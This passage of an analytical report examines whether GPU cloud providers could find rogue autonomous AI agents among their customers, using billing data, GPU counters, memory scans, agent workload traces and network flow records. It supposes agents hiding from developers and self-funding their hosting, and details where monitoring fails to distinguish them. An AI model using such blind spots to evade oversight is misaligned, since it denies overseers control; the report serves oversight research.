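| Active Vast.ai customers | 14,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
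| Multiplier to cover all other GPU clouds | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Active customers on all GPU clouds | 128,000 | 480,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Share with an agent-scale language-model workload | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Customers with such a workload | 13,000 | 120,000 | 580,000 |

For Runpod, the low, middle and high figures are 5%, 14% and 25% of a million developers. The 14% is the share of Vast.ai's customers who are active. The 25% is close to the most that Runpod's revenue would allow if its customers spent as much as Vast.ai's. For Vast.ai, the low figure is the March count, and the middle and high figures allow for growth since then.

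The multiplier is a guess. Modal has more revenue than Runpod, and there are about 200 other GPU clouds, including very large ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google. But many of these clouds serve a few big customers rather than thousands of small ones, and one person may have accounts with several.

The share in the fifth row is the weakest assumption. Language models are only part of what people run on rented GPUs. Runpod's *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*, a summary of the platform's usage, discusses image generation and video upscaling at length. It names Qwen as the most deployed self-hosted language model but doesn't give the overall split. Other customers train models or rent several servers at once. A quarter seems a sensible middle value, but a provider could replace it with a figure from its own records.

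The low estimate looks too low, because it is less than three times the 5,000 capable, always-on servers in SentinelLABS's scan, which counted only servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Some of those servers were in homes, though. Each end of the range also assumes that every guess errs in the same direction, so the true number is probably well inside the range. Far fewer customers would be running a model at any one moment, and fewer still would be running one day and night.

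The number of rogue agents among these customers is unknown and may be zero. If there were ten, they would be about one in 12,000 customers, using the middle estimate. At that rate, even a test that rarely made mistakes would flag many more lawful customers than rogue agents.

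## What can a GPU cloud see of what its customers run?

A GPU cloud provider knows which account is paying, which machine the account has rented and for how long. Whether it can learn more depends on who controls the software on that machine and what the provider has promised its customers.

### Five kinds of information

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts what providers can know about a customer into five categories, based on conversations, public information and the privacy policies of six large and small providers. The paper is meant to help governments oversee the biggest AI developers, but the categories apply just as well to a customer with one GPU.

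| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
| Technical billing data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
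| Server measurements | GPU core utilisation, use of memory bandwidth | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, datasets, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing data are the most reliable because the provider itself assigns the GPUs and counts the hours, but they reveal little about a small customer. If somebody rented one 32 GB card for a month and ran Qwen3.8-27B on it day and night, the bill would show a single card and about 730 hours. From that, the provider could rule out the larger open-weight models, which wouldn't fit on the card, but not a chatbot, image generation, video rendering or a machine that someone forgot to switch off.

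Cluster measurements are most useful for large jobs. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they have to keep exchanging results, and the traffic between servers follows recognisable patterns. A model that fits in one server produces no such traffic, though power draw would still show roughly when the customer's GPU was busy.

Server measurements are more detailed. Core utilisation shows how much of the time the chip is working, and memory bandwidth shows how fast it moves data in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such data to understand workloads and improve their services.

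Prompts are in the last category. They are the only information on the list that would directly show what an agent was trying to do, and the providers in the survey did not collect them.

### When a provider can't read its own GPU

On a large cloud, the customer usually rents a virtual machine, known as the guest. A program called a hypervisor creates the guests on the physical server and isolates them from each other.

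The simplest way to give a virtual machine a GPU is pass-through, in which the hypervisor assigns the whole physical card to one virtual machine, which then communicates with the card directly. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, describe this as the most common technique in public clouds. The slowdown was small in their tests, where training jobs took 13% longer on average than on the physical server. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) names Google Cloud as one provider that uses pass-through.

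Pass-through also stops the provider from reading the GPU's counters, which report its utilisation, memory use and clock speeds. Software normally reads these through NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the guest under pass-through. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, a passed-through GPU can be monitored only from within the virtual machine using it, not from the hypervisor. If an administrator runs NVIDIA's standard monitoring command on the host, the card is not listed.

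Other companies' documentation is consistent with this. Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines* warns that the host cannot use a GPU once a guest has it. Broadcom's *Virtual machine not utilizing attached NVIDIA GPUs despite hardware visibility*, a support article for VMware's hypervisor, tells customers with an idle GPU to look for the cause inside the guest, because the guest's operating system and drivers entirely control how the GPU is used. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* explains how a customer can send GPU readings to Amazon's monitoring service through a driver and a monitoring program that must run on the customer's own machine. Unless the customer sets this up, the readings stay in the guest.

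The provider still has the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely, whatever operating system it is running. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* lists what the controllers in its data-centre servers report. On H100 and H200 servers they report the average power of each GPU, and on B200 servers they report current power, total energy used and temperature. The page doesn't discuss pass-through, but the controller works independently of the hypervisor and the guest, so these readings should continue.

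Power and temperature are a poor substitute for the full set of counters because they can show that a GPU is working hard, but not directly how much of its memory is full, which would help in estimating the model's size. The newest hardware may report more. NVIDIA's manual for the GB200, a system that fills a whole rack, lists controller readings for GPU core activity and memory use, though NVIDIA notes that the available readings vary with hardware and firmware. However, an agent with a budget of $160 a month would not be renting a GB200.

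### The view from each kind of rental

Some clouds divide a physical GPU into several virtual ones and give each customer a share. NVIDIA's software for this runs partly on the host, so the provider gets the counters back. The software can report each program's name and how much of the GPU it is using, once a second. A provider could then notice that a customer was running, say, Ollama, without looking at any prompts.

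Containers reveal more than that because they run on the host's operating system. Whoever runs the host can list the customer's programs, read the GPU's counters and, with some effort, open the customer's files. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a monitoring program that runs on the server's own operating system and records GPU memory in use, clock speeds, memory errors and machine details such as the driver version. NVIDIA's stated reasons are fault-finding and capacity planning, but the same data would show that something had filled most of a GPU's memory for weeks.

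On marketplaces, the hosts of the cheapest rentals, such as a 32 GB card in a private owner's machine, may therefore be able to see more of what a customer runs than a large cloud can see in an expensive virtual machine. But the host may be a hobbyist with no security staff, and the marketplace holds the account records. They would have to share information to see as much as a single company that runs the machines and keeps the account records.

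A large cloud can also offer containers on machines it manages itself. AWS announced in *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) that customers of one such service could see each GPU's utilisation, memory and temperature by switching on a monitoring option.

With a managed endpoint, every prompt passes through the provider's software. The provider knows which model is running and how many tokens each customer uses. It could easily recognise an agent, since an agent's harness sends long prompts full of tool descriptions and results. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider.

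The table shows what a provider could technically observe, whether or not it ever does.

| Form of rental | GPU's own counters | Customer's programs | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole physical server | No, only the controller's readings | Not in normal operation | Not in normal operation |
| Virtual machine with a passed-through GPU | No, only the controller's readings | By scanning the guest's memory or disk | Possibly, by the same means |
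| Virtual machine with a shared GPU | Yes | Names of programs that use the GPU, and more by scanning | Possibly, by scanning |
| Container | Yes, for whoever runs the host | Yes | Yes, with some effort |
| Serverless function | Yes | Yes, because the customer uploads them | Usually, because requests arrive through the provider |
| Managed model endpoint | Yes | The provider's own programs | Yes |

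### Scanning a virtual machine's memory

Google already inspects some customers' virtual machines from the outside. Its Virtual Machine Threat Detection is built into the hypervisor and reads a running machine's memory without pausing it. According to Google Cloud, it scans a machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that.

The scanner mainly looks for software that mines cryptocurrency. It computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the programs in memory and compares them with the hashes of known mining software. It also searches for patterns typical of mining software, such as fixed numbers used in mining calculations. A separate scan copies the machine's disk at least once a day and checks the executable files for known malware.

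Google designed the service to protect customers from intruders. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which introduced it in 2022, cited a finding that 86% of compromised cloud machines had been used for mining. The service is on by default for customers who pay for a premium security package, but they can turn it off. Its warnings go to the customer, so a rogue agent with its own account would receive them itself. The scanner also can't read Confidential VMs, which are virtual machines that encrypt their memory.

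A provider could use the same method to look for a program that serves language models, such as vLLM, or for a harness such as OpenClaw. It could also look for weights, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same bytes. Google describes scanning only the guest's memory and disk, not the GPU's memory, where most of the weights would be while the model was running. But the downloaded file would normally still be on the disk. The provider would need a fingerprint for each published version of each model.

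Google can treat a match for mining software as a serious threat by default, because there is rarely a good reason for it to be on a company's server. A match for language-model software would be weaker evidence of a rogue agent, because serving Qwen with vLLM is an ordinary use of a GPU cloud. On the middle estimate, 120,000 of the 480,000 active GPU cloud customers run an agent-scale language-model workload, so a perfect scan for language models would cut the number of candidates to a quarter. If ten of those customers were rogue agents, their share of the candidates would rise from one in 48,000 to one in 12,000. A scan for harnesses would narrow the field further, but the remaining customers would include all the hobbyists with personal agents.

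Fingerprints would work much better against an agent that somebody had already caught. If investigators recovered a copy of it, its harness might contain files that no lawful customer had, and providers could search for those files as they search for malware. Providers could also search for stolen weights if a developer gave them the hashes of its private model, which would not reveal the model itself. A match on an unknown customer's machine would be very strong evidence of theft. Neither approach would find a new agent that ran a public model with ordinary software.

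### Why providers don't read their customers' data

According to Heim and colleagues, providers promise not to access customer data without permission unless they have to do so to keep their systems healthy or comply with the law. Internal rules usually require a record of who looked at the data, when, and with what authorisation. The survey's statement that providers typically can't inspect code and data partly reflects these rules, since whoever runs a container host often has the technical means to inspect both.

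Much of the data also belongs to people who have never dealt with the provider. A startup's chatbot handles its users' conversations, and a batch job may process a million support emails. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR restrict what a provider may do with this data. To search it all for rogue agents, the provider would have to read the messages of a very large number of people who are not suspected of anything.

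Providers also have a commercial reason not to inspect what customers run. Customers' code and specially trained models may be their most valuable property, and some of the largest clouds sell their own AI models. A provider that started reading prompts would also lose some customers who host their own models for privacy.

Even hardware readings can reveal things a customer would rather keep private. *Energon* (2025) describes how one customer on a shared GPU could work out the architecture of a neighbour's model from the GPU's power and temperature readings. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) gives leaks of this kind as the reason public clouds restrict access to hardware telemetry. The danger in these cases comes from other customers rather than the provider. Heim and colleagues think a provider that used such measurements for oversight should state in its terms of service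 how it collects, stores and uses them.

Inspection is still possible. The law already requires providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and Google's scanner shows that automated systems can search a customer's memory without a person reading it. But both look for things that are illegal or almost always unwanted. If a law required providers to search for open-weight models, they would mostly find customers using the service as intended.

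To find a rogue agent among a GPU cloud's customers, a person or program would have to read the prompts. Prompts would probably be the best evidence available, since an agent's notes to itself might show that it was hiding from its developer or looking for a way to pay next month's bill. They would not always be enough, because a personal agent may have instructions to manage its own hosting budget, and an agent's prompts may stay the same after its owner dies.

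Customers could also volunteer some information. Many recent processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement about it. A customer could use this to prove that it was running a certain model without showing the provider anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques promising but not yet proven in production. Such a proof would not distinguish a rogue agent from a hobbyist, because both could truthfully show that they were running Qwen.

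### Why most oversight proposals start from scale

Heim and colleagues avoid most of these problems by suggesting that providers first pick out the few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, and ignore the vast majority of workloads. In 2024, enough hardware meant tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network.

The threshold they had in mind came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that this would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would need more than 1,800 years. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, but researchers still tend to think in terms of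 large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari call hidden training on a single GPU "much less important" than training on many, and observe that governance proposals generally don't cover consumer hardware.

This approach is sensible for training. New and dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in models that take enormous computing power to train. Few customers can afford that much, so a provider can investigate each of them properly and spare smaller customers the paperwork. The provider can also do the initial screening with billing data alone, which it already has and which customers can hardly falsify.

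At least one proposal applies regardless of scale. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues chose not to analyse that part of the rules. Critics had argued that it would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and American companies' competitiveness.

The number of GPUs an agent rents is unrelated to whether anyone is in charge of it. A rogue agent on a 32 GB card would be running a model that its developer had trained long before, on hardware that may well have met the threshold. A filter for large customers would therefore pass over the agent, along with nearly all of the 120,000 lawful customers in the middle estimate.

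*Governing Through the Cloud* briefly considers something close to a rogue agent. It mentions that a provider might one day shut down an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. A provider can already close any account, but according to the paper, it cannot currently act against a particular model because of that model's behavior without looking at the customer's code or data.

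Heim and colleagues also suggest that regulators could eventually set thresholds by features other than size, including a system's access to the outside world and its ability to act with little supervision. These features describe a rogue agent far better than a count of operations does, but they also describe a lawful OpenClaw agent that its owner has left running for the weekend. Neither feature appears in billing data.

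## Can GPU measurements single out an agent's inference?

A provider that can read a GPU's counters can learn much more about what a customer is running than it could from billing records, because different programs use the chip in different ways. Researchers have become good at recognising AI training from these measurements. An agent's inference is harder to identify because so many lawful customers also run inference.

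### Why a workload leaves a trace

Every GPU program fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic on them. Programs differ in the balance between the two and in the timing of the work. A chip draws more power when more of its circuits are switching, and it heats up as it draws more power.

When a GPU runs a language model, reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, while generating tokens is mostly fetching the model's weights from memory. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is a 17 GB file, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion in all. To generate one token, the GPU fetches the whole 17 GB and does those 54 billion operations, which is about three per byte. It processes the tokens of a prompt together, so for a 1,000-token prompt it fetches each weight once and uses it 1,000 times, or about 3,200 operations per byte. A data-centre GPU can do a few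 hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of its arithmetic units are waiting for memory while it generates text for a single user.

Measurements show this difference. In *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025), limiting a GPU's power slowed prompt reading more than token generation. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into an H200 while it ran a very small language model. He fitted a statistical model to recordings that contained no prompt reading, and it then flagged every five-second stretch of prompt reading as unfamiliar.

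The GPU utilisation counter is of limited help because it doesn't measure how much of the chip is in use. Cankur and colleagues explain that it gives the share of time in which at least one piece of code is running on the GPU. A GPU that is writing text for one agent could therefore report close to 100%. Power and memory activity are better guides, but they don't identify inference by themselves. Memory speed was the main limit for 81% of jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, where much of the work has nothing to do with language models.

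### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari ran the fullest test of what ordinary GPU counters can reveal. They read nine counters once a second: core utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs have provided these readings for about ten years, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, including rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

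They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, the spread of the readings and how regularly they repeated. They used a random forest, made up of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, to label each window as training or not. On runs that were not used to build the forest, it labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It correctly labelled 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training.

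The forest needed the pattern over time to do this. In a separate test of 286 setups that involved no training, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, and some prompt reading matched training almost exactly. But training also repeats a cycle in which the model processes some text, and the software works out how each weight should change and then updates the weights.

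The forest also needed training data from varied hardware. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever model was left out. But it often classified fewer than half of the windows from data-centre GPUs correctly after training on a single consumer card. A marketplace with dozens of different cards would need recordings from a good selection of them.

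Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work. The random forest caught most of it but missed more than half in the hardest case.

All of these figures concern whether a GPU is training a model. A rogue agent running Qwen would be doing inference, and the forest would correctly label it as inference, along with the startup's chatbot and the hobbyist's personal agent. The 98.9% is therefore not a sensitivity for rogue agents, and the 3.06% is not the share of lawful customers that a search for rogue agents would flag. The 3.06% is a share of half-minute windows, not of customers, and a machine that runs for 30 days produces 86,400 windows.

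A provider could still use the method to rule out some customers. Rahman and Tajdari describe a two-stage version that first separates AI from other work and then separates training from inference. If it worked perfectly, the provider would be left with everyone who runs inference. This is slightly worse than scanning disks for language-model software, because the remaining customers would include those who generate images or transcribe speech. The study also didn't test a server that answers many users at once, as a startup's chatbot server normally does.

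### Measuring the current from outside

A provider that can't read the counters of a passed-through GPU could still measure the card's power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

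This approach doesn't depend on any software that the customer controls, but somebody has to fit and maintain a sensor on every GPU. The controllers already built into servers may not be able to replace these sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256, but that still left about 39,000 readings a second, and a server controller reports power far less often than that. It also supplies only one or two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. Neither study tested how well a classifier would work with slow power readings alone.

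### Estimating the model's size

A provider might learn more from the detailed performance counters that programmers use to tune their code. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such counters to check what model a GPU is running. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, distinguishing one family of inference from another.

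The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows how part of this works. A model's width and number of layers determine the size of its matrix multiplications, so Wave checks whether a model of a claimed size could have produced the operations and bytes that the counters record. The tests used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, with claimed limits 25% above or below the true size. One use is to check that a cloud service is running a model at least as large as it promised.

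A provider could do the reverse and estimate the size of a customer's model. But Rahman and Tajdari report that reading the detailed counters adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. An agent that normally writes 50 tokens a second would write between one and four, and any paying customer would notice that slowdown. The estimate would also be of limited use if the model were a popular size, such as 27 billion parameters, because many other customers would be running models of that size.

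### Probes and anomaly detectors

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the observer trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The observer sends the GPU small tasks that need a known amount of work and times the answers. If another program is using the same cores, the answers arrive late. Some tasks can be split among thousands of threads, some must run step by step, and some use the circuits that handle a model's matrix multiplications. Another test uses timing to check whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

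A company that owns its servers has little need for this method, since it can trust its own hardware. It might suit a marketplace that wanted to check strangers' machines, but the probes would take computing time from the customer. Monfared and colleagues present their results as rough signs that a GPU is busy. They don't claim to identify the program, let alone who is running it.

Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that departs from what is normal, without needing examples of what it is meant to find. That sounds promising, given that there are no confirmed rogue agents to learn from. Chen and colleagues' system, Unveil, is designed for cloud operators who can't see inside their customers' machines. It takes readings ten times a second and divides them into overlapping three-second windows. Three statistical methods compare each window with the earlier ones from the same workload, and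 the system flags a window if at least two of them find it unusual. Monitoring slowed the customer's work by less than 2%. (Some of the readings come from NVIDIA's monitoring command, so the operator would presumably lose those for a passed-through GPU.)

Unveil looks for faults that waste computing power, such as a program running on a processor too far from the network card. It recovered a 7% loss of throughput in one case and cut inference delays by up to 43% in another. Comparing a workload with its own past makes sense for this purpose, but a rogue agent that behaved the same way from its first hour would look normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may likewise miss a fault that is present at the start and stays completely stable.

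The method seems better suited to hijacked machines, where the workload changes after the intrusion. The change can be large if the intruder's program uses the GPU in an unusual way. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes tests with a stand-in for mining software on an L40S, a data-centre GPU. The program drew a steady 87 watts, about a quarter of what the training workload drew, while the counter for core activity stayed at zero. No ordinary workload in the tests had that combination. Running Qwen on a rented GPU does not use the hardware in such an unusual way.

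Comparing each customer with all the others would not solve the problem, because it would flag any rare workload, and many lawful experiments are rarer than a personal agent.

### How an agent's requests differ

These methods might at least separate agents from chatbots and batch jobs, even if they can't find a rogue agent directly. Several recent studies have recorded how agents use models, mainly to help engineers reduce serving costs. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares a number of these recordings.

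| Recording | Type of use | Requests per session | Average input per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Open conversation | 2.3 | 1,400 tokens |
| A service for business customers | Single requests from other software | 1.0 | 900 tokens |
| A commercial coding service | Coding agent | 1.6 | 5,700 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Coding agent taking a test | 46.8 | 22,000 tokens |
| TraceLab | Coding agents in daily use | 83.4 | 154,000 tokens |

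The average request in TraceLab has an input about 110 times as long as in WildChat. But agents also differ greatly from one another. The commercial coding service looks more like a chatbot than like TraceLab, though its recording covers only two hours.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these recordings. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The sessions span roughly eight months and contain about 357,000 model calls and 433,000 tool calls.

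Most of the long input is text the model has already processed. In a typical step, about 119,000 tokens came from the cache, 875 were new, and the model wrote 214. Across the whole collection, the servers took 95.7% of input tokens from the cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its tests, the average input was up to 560 times as long as the output, but the new part was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long as the output, and processing it took a small fraction of the model's time.

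The GPU does hardly any arithmetic for text that is already in the cache, so an agent's step looks much like a chatbot's answer to a fairly short message. A rented card that reads 2,000 tokens a second and writes 50 would read the 875 new tokens in under half a second, then spend more than four seconds writing the 214 tokens of output. Without the cache, it would have to read nearly 120,000 tokens before every step, which would take about a minute of heavy arithmetic and leave an obvious trace.

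The GPU still fetches the cache from memory for every token the model writes. For Qwen3.8-27B, 119,000 tokens of cache take up 7.8 GB, so the GPU fetches about 25 GB per token instead of 17 GB, and the agent's text comes out about a third more slowly. But the memory is equally busy in both cases, and the counters don't record how many tokens the model writes. The amount of memory in use may not help either, because programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp usually set aside space for the cache when they start, so the reading is the same whether the text is short or long.

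### Pauses and working hours

The GPU can sit idle for a large part of an agent's job while tools run. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured ten agent applications, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, tools and other components took at least as much time as the model. In TraceLab, tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all the time spent on tools.

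Counters read once a second would miss most very short pauses but catch the long ones. A provider might see GPU activity in bursts of a few seconds, with irregular gaps between them. If the harness runs on the same machine, the CPU may be busy while the GPU is idle, for instance when the agent is testing code it has written. A provider can usually see how busy a virtual machine's CPU is, even if it can't read the GPU's counters. This alternation between GPU and CPU activity is probably the best hardware sign of an agent, although no study seems to have tested it as one.

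People also cause gaps, since a private GPU sits idle while the person chatting with a model on it reads the answer, thinks and types. Most of TraceLab's cache misses came from such breaks, because the companies serving the models had cleared the cache before the developer replied. Chang and colleagues also examined 178,799 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that many minutes or hours often passed between steps.

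A shared chatbot server has fewer idle gaps because the GPU can work on one user's question while another user is reading. It can also process several questions together, using each fetched weight for all of them. A busy chatbot therefore keeps the GPU more evenly loaded and makes it draw more power than a single agent does, but several copies of an agent on one GPU would produce the same effect.

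Working hours are the easiest difference to see, since even hourly power readings would show them. But a chatbot with customers on several continents may have no quiet hours, and a rogue agent might spend long periods waiting, for instance for a client's reply. Any description of a rogue agent's daily pattern of activity is guesswork, because TraceLab's agents all worked for developers, and nobody has published a comparable recording of an agent under no one's control.

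The table gives a rough judgement of which differences a provider could measure, assuming that it can read the GPU's counters once a second.

| Difference | How agents compare with chat and batch work | What remains in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Length of input | Often ten to a hundred times longer | Very little, because the cache replaces most of the reading |
| New text per step | Hundreds of tokens, sometimes thousands | Short bursts of power, similar to those from chat messages |
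| Pauses | Waits for tools, from milliseconds to hours | Pauses of a few seconds or more, unless several copies share the GPU |
| Activity of the ordinary processor | Often high while a tool runs | Visible if the harness is on the same machine |
| Daily rhythm | Possibly none | Clear after a few days |

These signs might let a provider rule out busy chatbots, which is hard to do from hours of use alone. It would have more trouble with a quiet chatbot or a researcher who tries something every few minutes. A threshold low enough to catch most agents would also catch many of these customers.

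### Two customers with the same setup

Even if a provider solved all of those problems and could identify autonomous agents without error, it couldn't use the same measurements to tell rogue agents from lawful personal ones.

If two customers run Qwen3.6-27B in OpenClaw on the same kind of GPU and give it similar work, their GPUs do the same arithmetic. The readings don't depend on who is responsible for the agent, so a more precise sensor wouldn't help tell the two customers apart.

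A rogue agent might do different work from lawful agents. It would have to earn money and pay for its hosting, and it would never wait for an owner to return. These differences could affect the timing of its requests, but lawful agents already vary so much that unusual timing is weak evidence of a rogue agent. The median session in TraceLab had 15 steps that followed a tool result, while one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. The median session would have cost $0.61 at the model companies' prices, and one in a hundred would have cost more than $178. These sessions came from 43 people doing the same kind of work, so the range across a whole GPU cloud must be far wider.

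Asking customers what they are running wouldn't help either. In the test Kimpson designed for this situation, a GPU's operator declares what the GPU is doing, and an inspector checks that the current matches. The test works well when an operator lies about a training run, but a rogue agent could truthfully declare that it was running inference on an open-weight model.

### The missing experiment

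An experiment could answer the more modest question of whether GPU measurements can separate autonomous agents from other inference, but no published study appears to have done so. Rahman and Tajdari recorded plenty of language-model inference but did not compare agents with chat. Chang and colleagues ran real agents on controlled hardware, but they were studying what slowed the agents down. Gargiulo and Kulp treated all inference as one class.

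A suitable experiment would run one model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, on identical cards with identical server software. Some machines would answer chat messages at the times real users sent them, some would process batches of documents, and the rest would run agents, some with a person giving instructions and some left alone for weeks. The agents would need to use several harnesses and do many kinds of task, because otherwise a classifier trained on the measurements might only learn to recognise one harness, such as OpenClaw. The researchers should report separate results for all the GPU's counters and for only the readings from a server's controller, because many providers have only the latter.

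They should also report errors per account. Thousands of windows from one machine resemble each other, so a classifier that does well on windows may have only memorized a few machines. To prevent this, each account's data must be used for either training or testing, but not both. A provider needs to know what share of chatbots, batch jobs and supervised agents the classifier would flag after watching each of them for a week or a month.

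Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of accounts. Even if the classifier flagged none of 300 lawful accounts, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Researchers would need about 3,000 accounts without a false flag to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%. At $5.28 a day for a 32 GB card, renting 3,000 cards for a week would cost about $111,000. A GPU cloud could run the test for less by asking existing customers to take part and tell the researchers what they were running.

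The experiment should include one comparison in which the classifier ought to fail. Two groups of machines would run the same unattended agent on the same tasks, but only one group would have a named owner on file. If the classifier could tell the groups apart better than chance, it would have picked up some accident of the setup, such as a warmer rack, and the researchers would have reason to doubt their other results too.

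## What does network traffic give away?

A rented machine has to exchange data with the internet through equipment the customer doesn't control. Whoever runs that equipment can record the traffic, even without access to the GPU's counters. Most of the traffic is encrypted, but they can still see its endpoints, timing and volume.

### What a flow record contains

A flow record summarizes a network connection, or a minute or more of its traffic. It lists the addresses of the two machines, the port at each end (a number that identifies the service the data is for), the protocol, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. Some cloud providers also record whether a firewall allowed the connection. Engineers use these records to find faults, charge for traffic and investigate break-ins.

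Suppose a customer downloaded the 17 GB file for Qwen3.8-27B over a connection of one gigabit per second. The record would show that the machine received 17 GB in a little over two minutes, probably through port 443, which encrypted websites use. It wouldn't include the file's name, and it might not identify the website either, because many sites use content delivery networks, where unrelated sites share addresses. A provider that runs the customer's DNS service, which looks up the address belonging to a site's name, could find some of the website names in its logs.

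On a marketplace, the traffic goes through the host's internet connection, so the marketplace may have no flow records. Similarly, with a reseller such as Modal, the machine's owner may have the flow records while the reseller has the account records.

### The traffic of a self-hosted agent

The first large transfer would normally be the model, ranging from 17 GB for the 4-bit Qwen to 1.5 TB for Kimi K3. Its size might indicate which model the customer intends to run. But ordinary customers who self-host open-weight models also have to transfer the weights, and researchers download datasets of similar size.

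If the agent's harness runs on another machine, every step of the agent reaches the GPU server as a network request. The harness usually resends the whole prompt each time, even when the GPU has most of it cached and can skip processing it. Network traffic therefore shows how long the prompts are, which the GPU's counters mostly do not. The typical step in TraceLab has 120,000 tokens of input, which would come to about 540 KB at about 4.5 characters per token. The reply of 214 tokens is only about 1 KB of text, and would stay well under 100 KB even if the server streamed it and added a few hundred bytes of packaging to each token. A chatbot receives shorter messages and often sends back more data than it receives.

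This imbalance is a reasonable sign of an agent, but ordinary customers' agents produce it too. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports on 2.2 million requests to a GLM-5.3 service over four days. The median request had 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and 200 to 500 output tokens. A service that summarises long documents would show a similar imbalance.

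Heavy uploading is also a weak sign in any one session. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, found unusually heavy uploads in 9% of agent sessions and 0.5% of human ones. In the paper's own small test, which used simulated traffic on one machine, 4 of 60 agent sessions and none of the 120 others were upload-heavy. At Cisco's rates, a provider that flagged every such session would miss 91% of agent sessions and raise about one false alarm for a person with 200 sessions. Counting over hundreds of sessions would separate agents from people much better, but the provider would still have to tell rogue agents from lawful ones.

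If the harness runs on the GPU server, the prompts and replies never leave the machine. The provider sees only the tool calls that go out to the internet, such as fetching a web page, sending an email or installing a software package. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) makes this point about company laptops, where network monitoring doesn't detect local models.

Canale and Soulis also describe a more general problem, the "behavioural twin". For any agent, there could be a program that runs the same commands and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a service unrelated to AI. They tested this on a Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating each test five times. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs,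 because it also checked which software was running and whether it was contacting one of 184 known addresses or address patterns of language-model services. A GPU cloud would struggle to copy this method because the detector runs on the monitored machine, and an agent with its own model has no outside model service to contact.

| Step | What flow records show | Lawful customers with similar records |
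|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | 17 GB to 1.5 TB arriving within minutes or hours | Anyone who self-hosts a model, and many who download datasets |
| Requests from a harness elsewhere | Far more data arriving than leaving, often from a single address | Personal agents, coding assistants, document summarisers |
| Tool calls from a harness on the same machine | Irregular connections to many sites and services | Personal agents, web scrapers, automated software tests |
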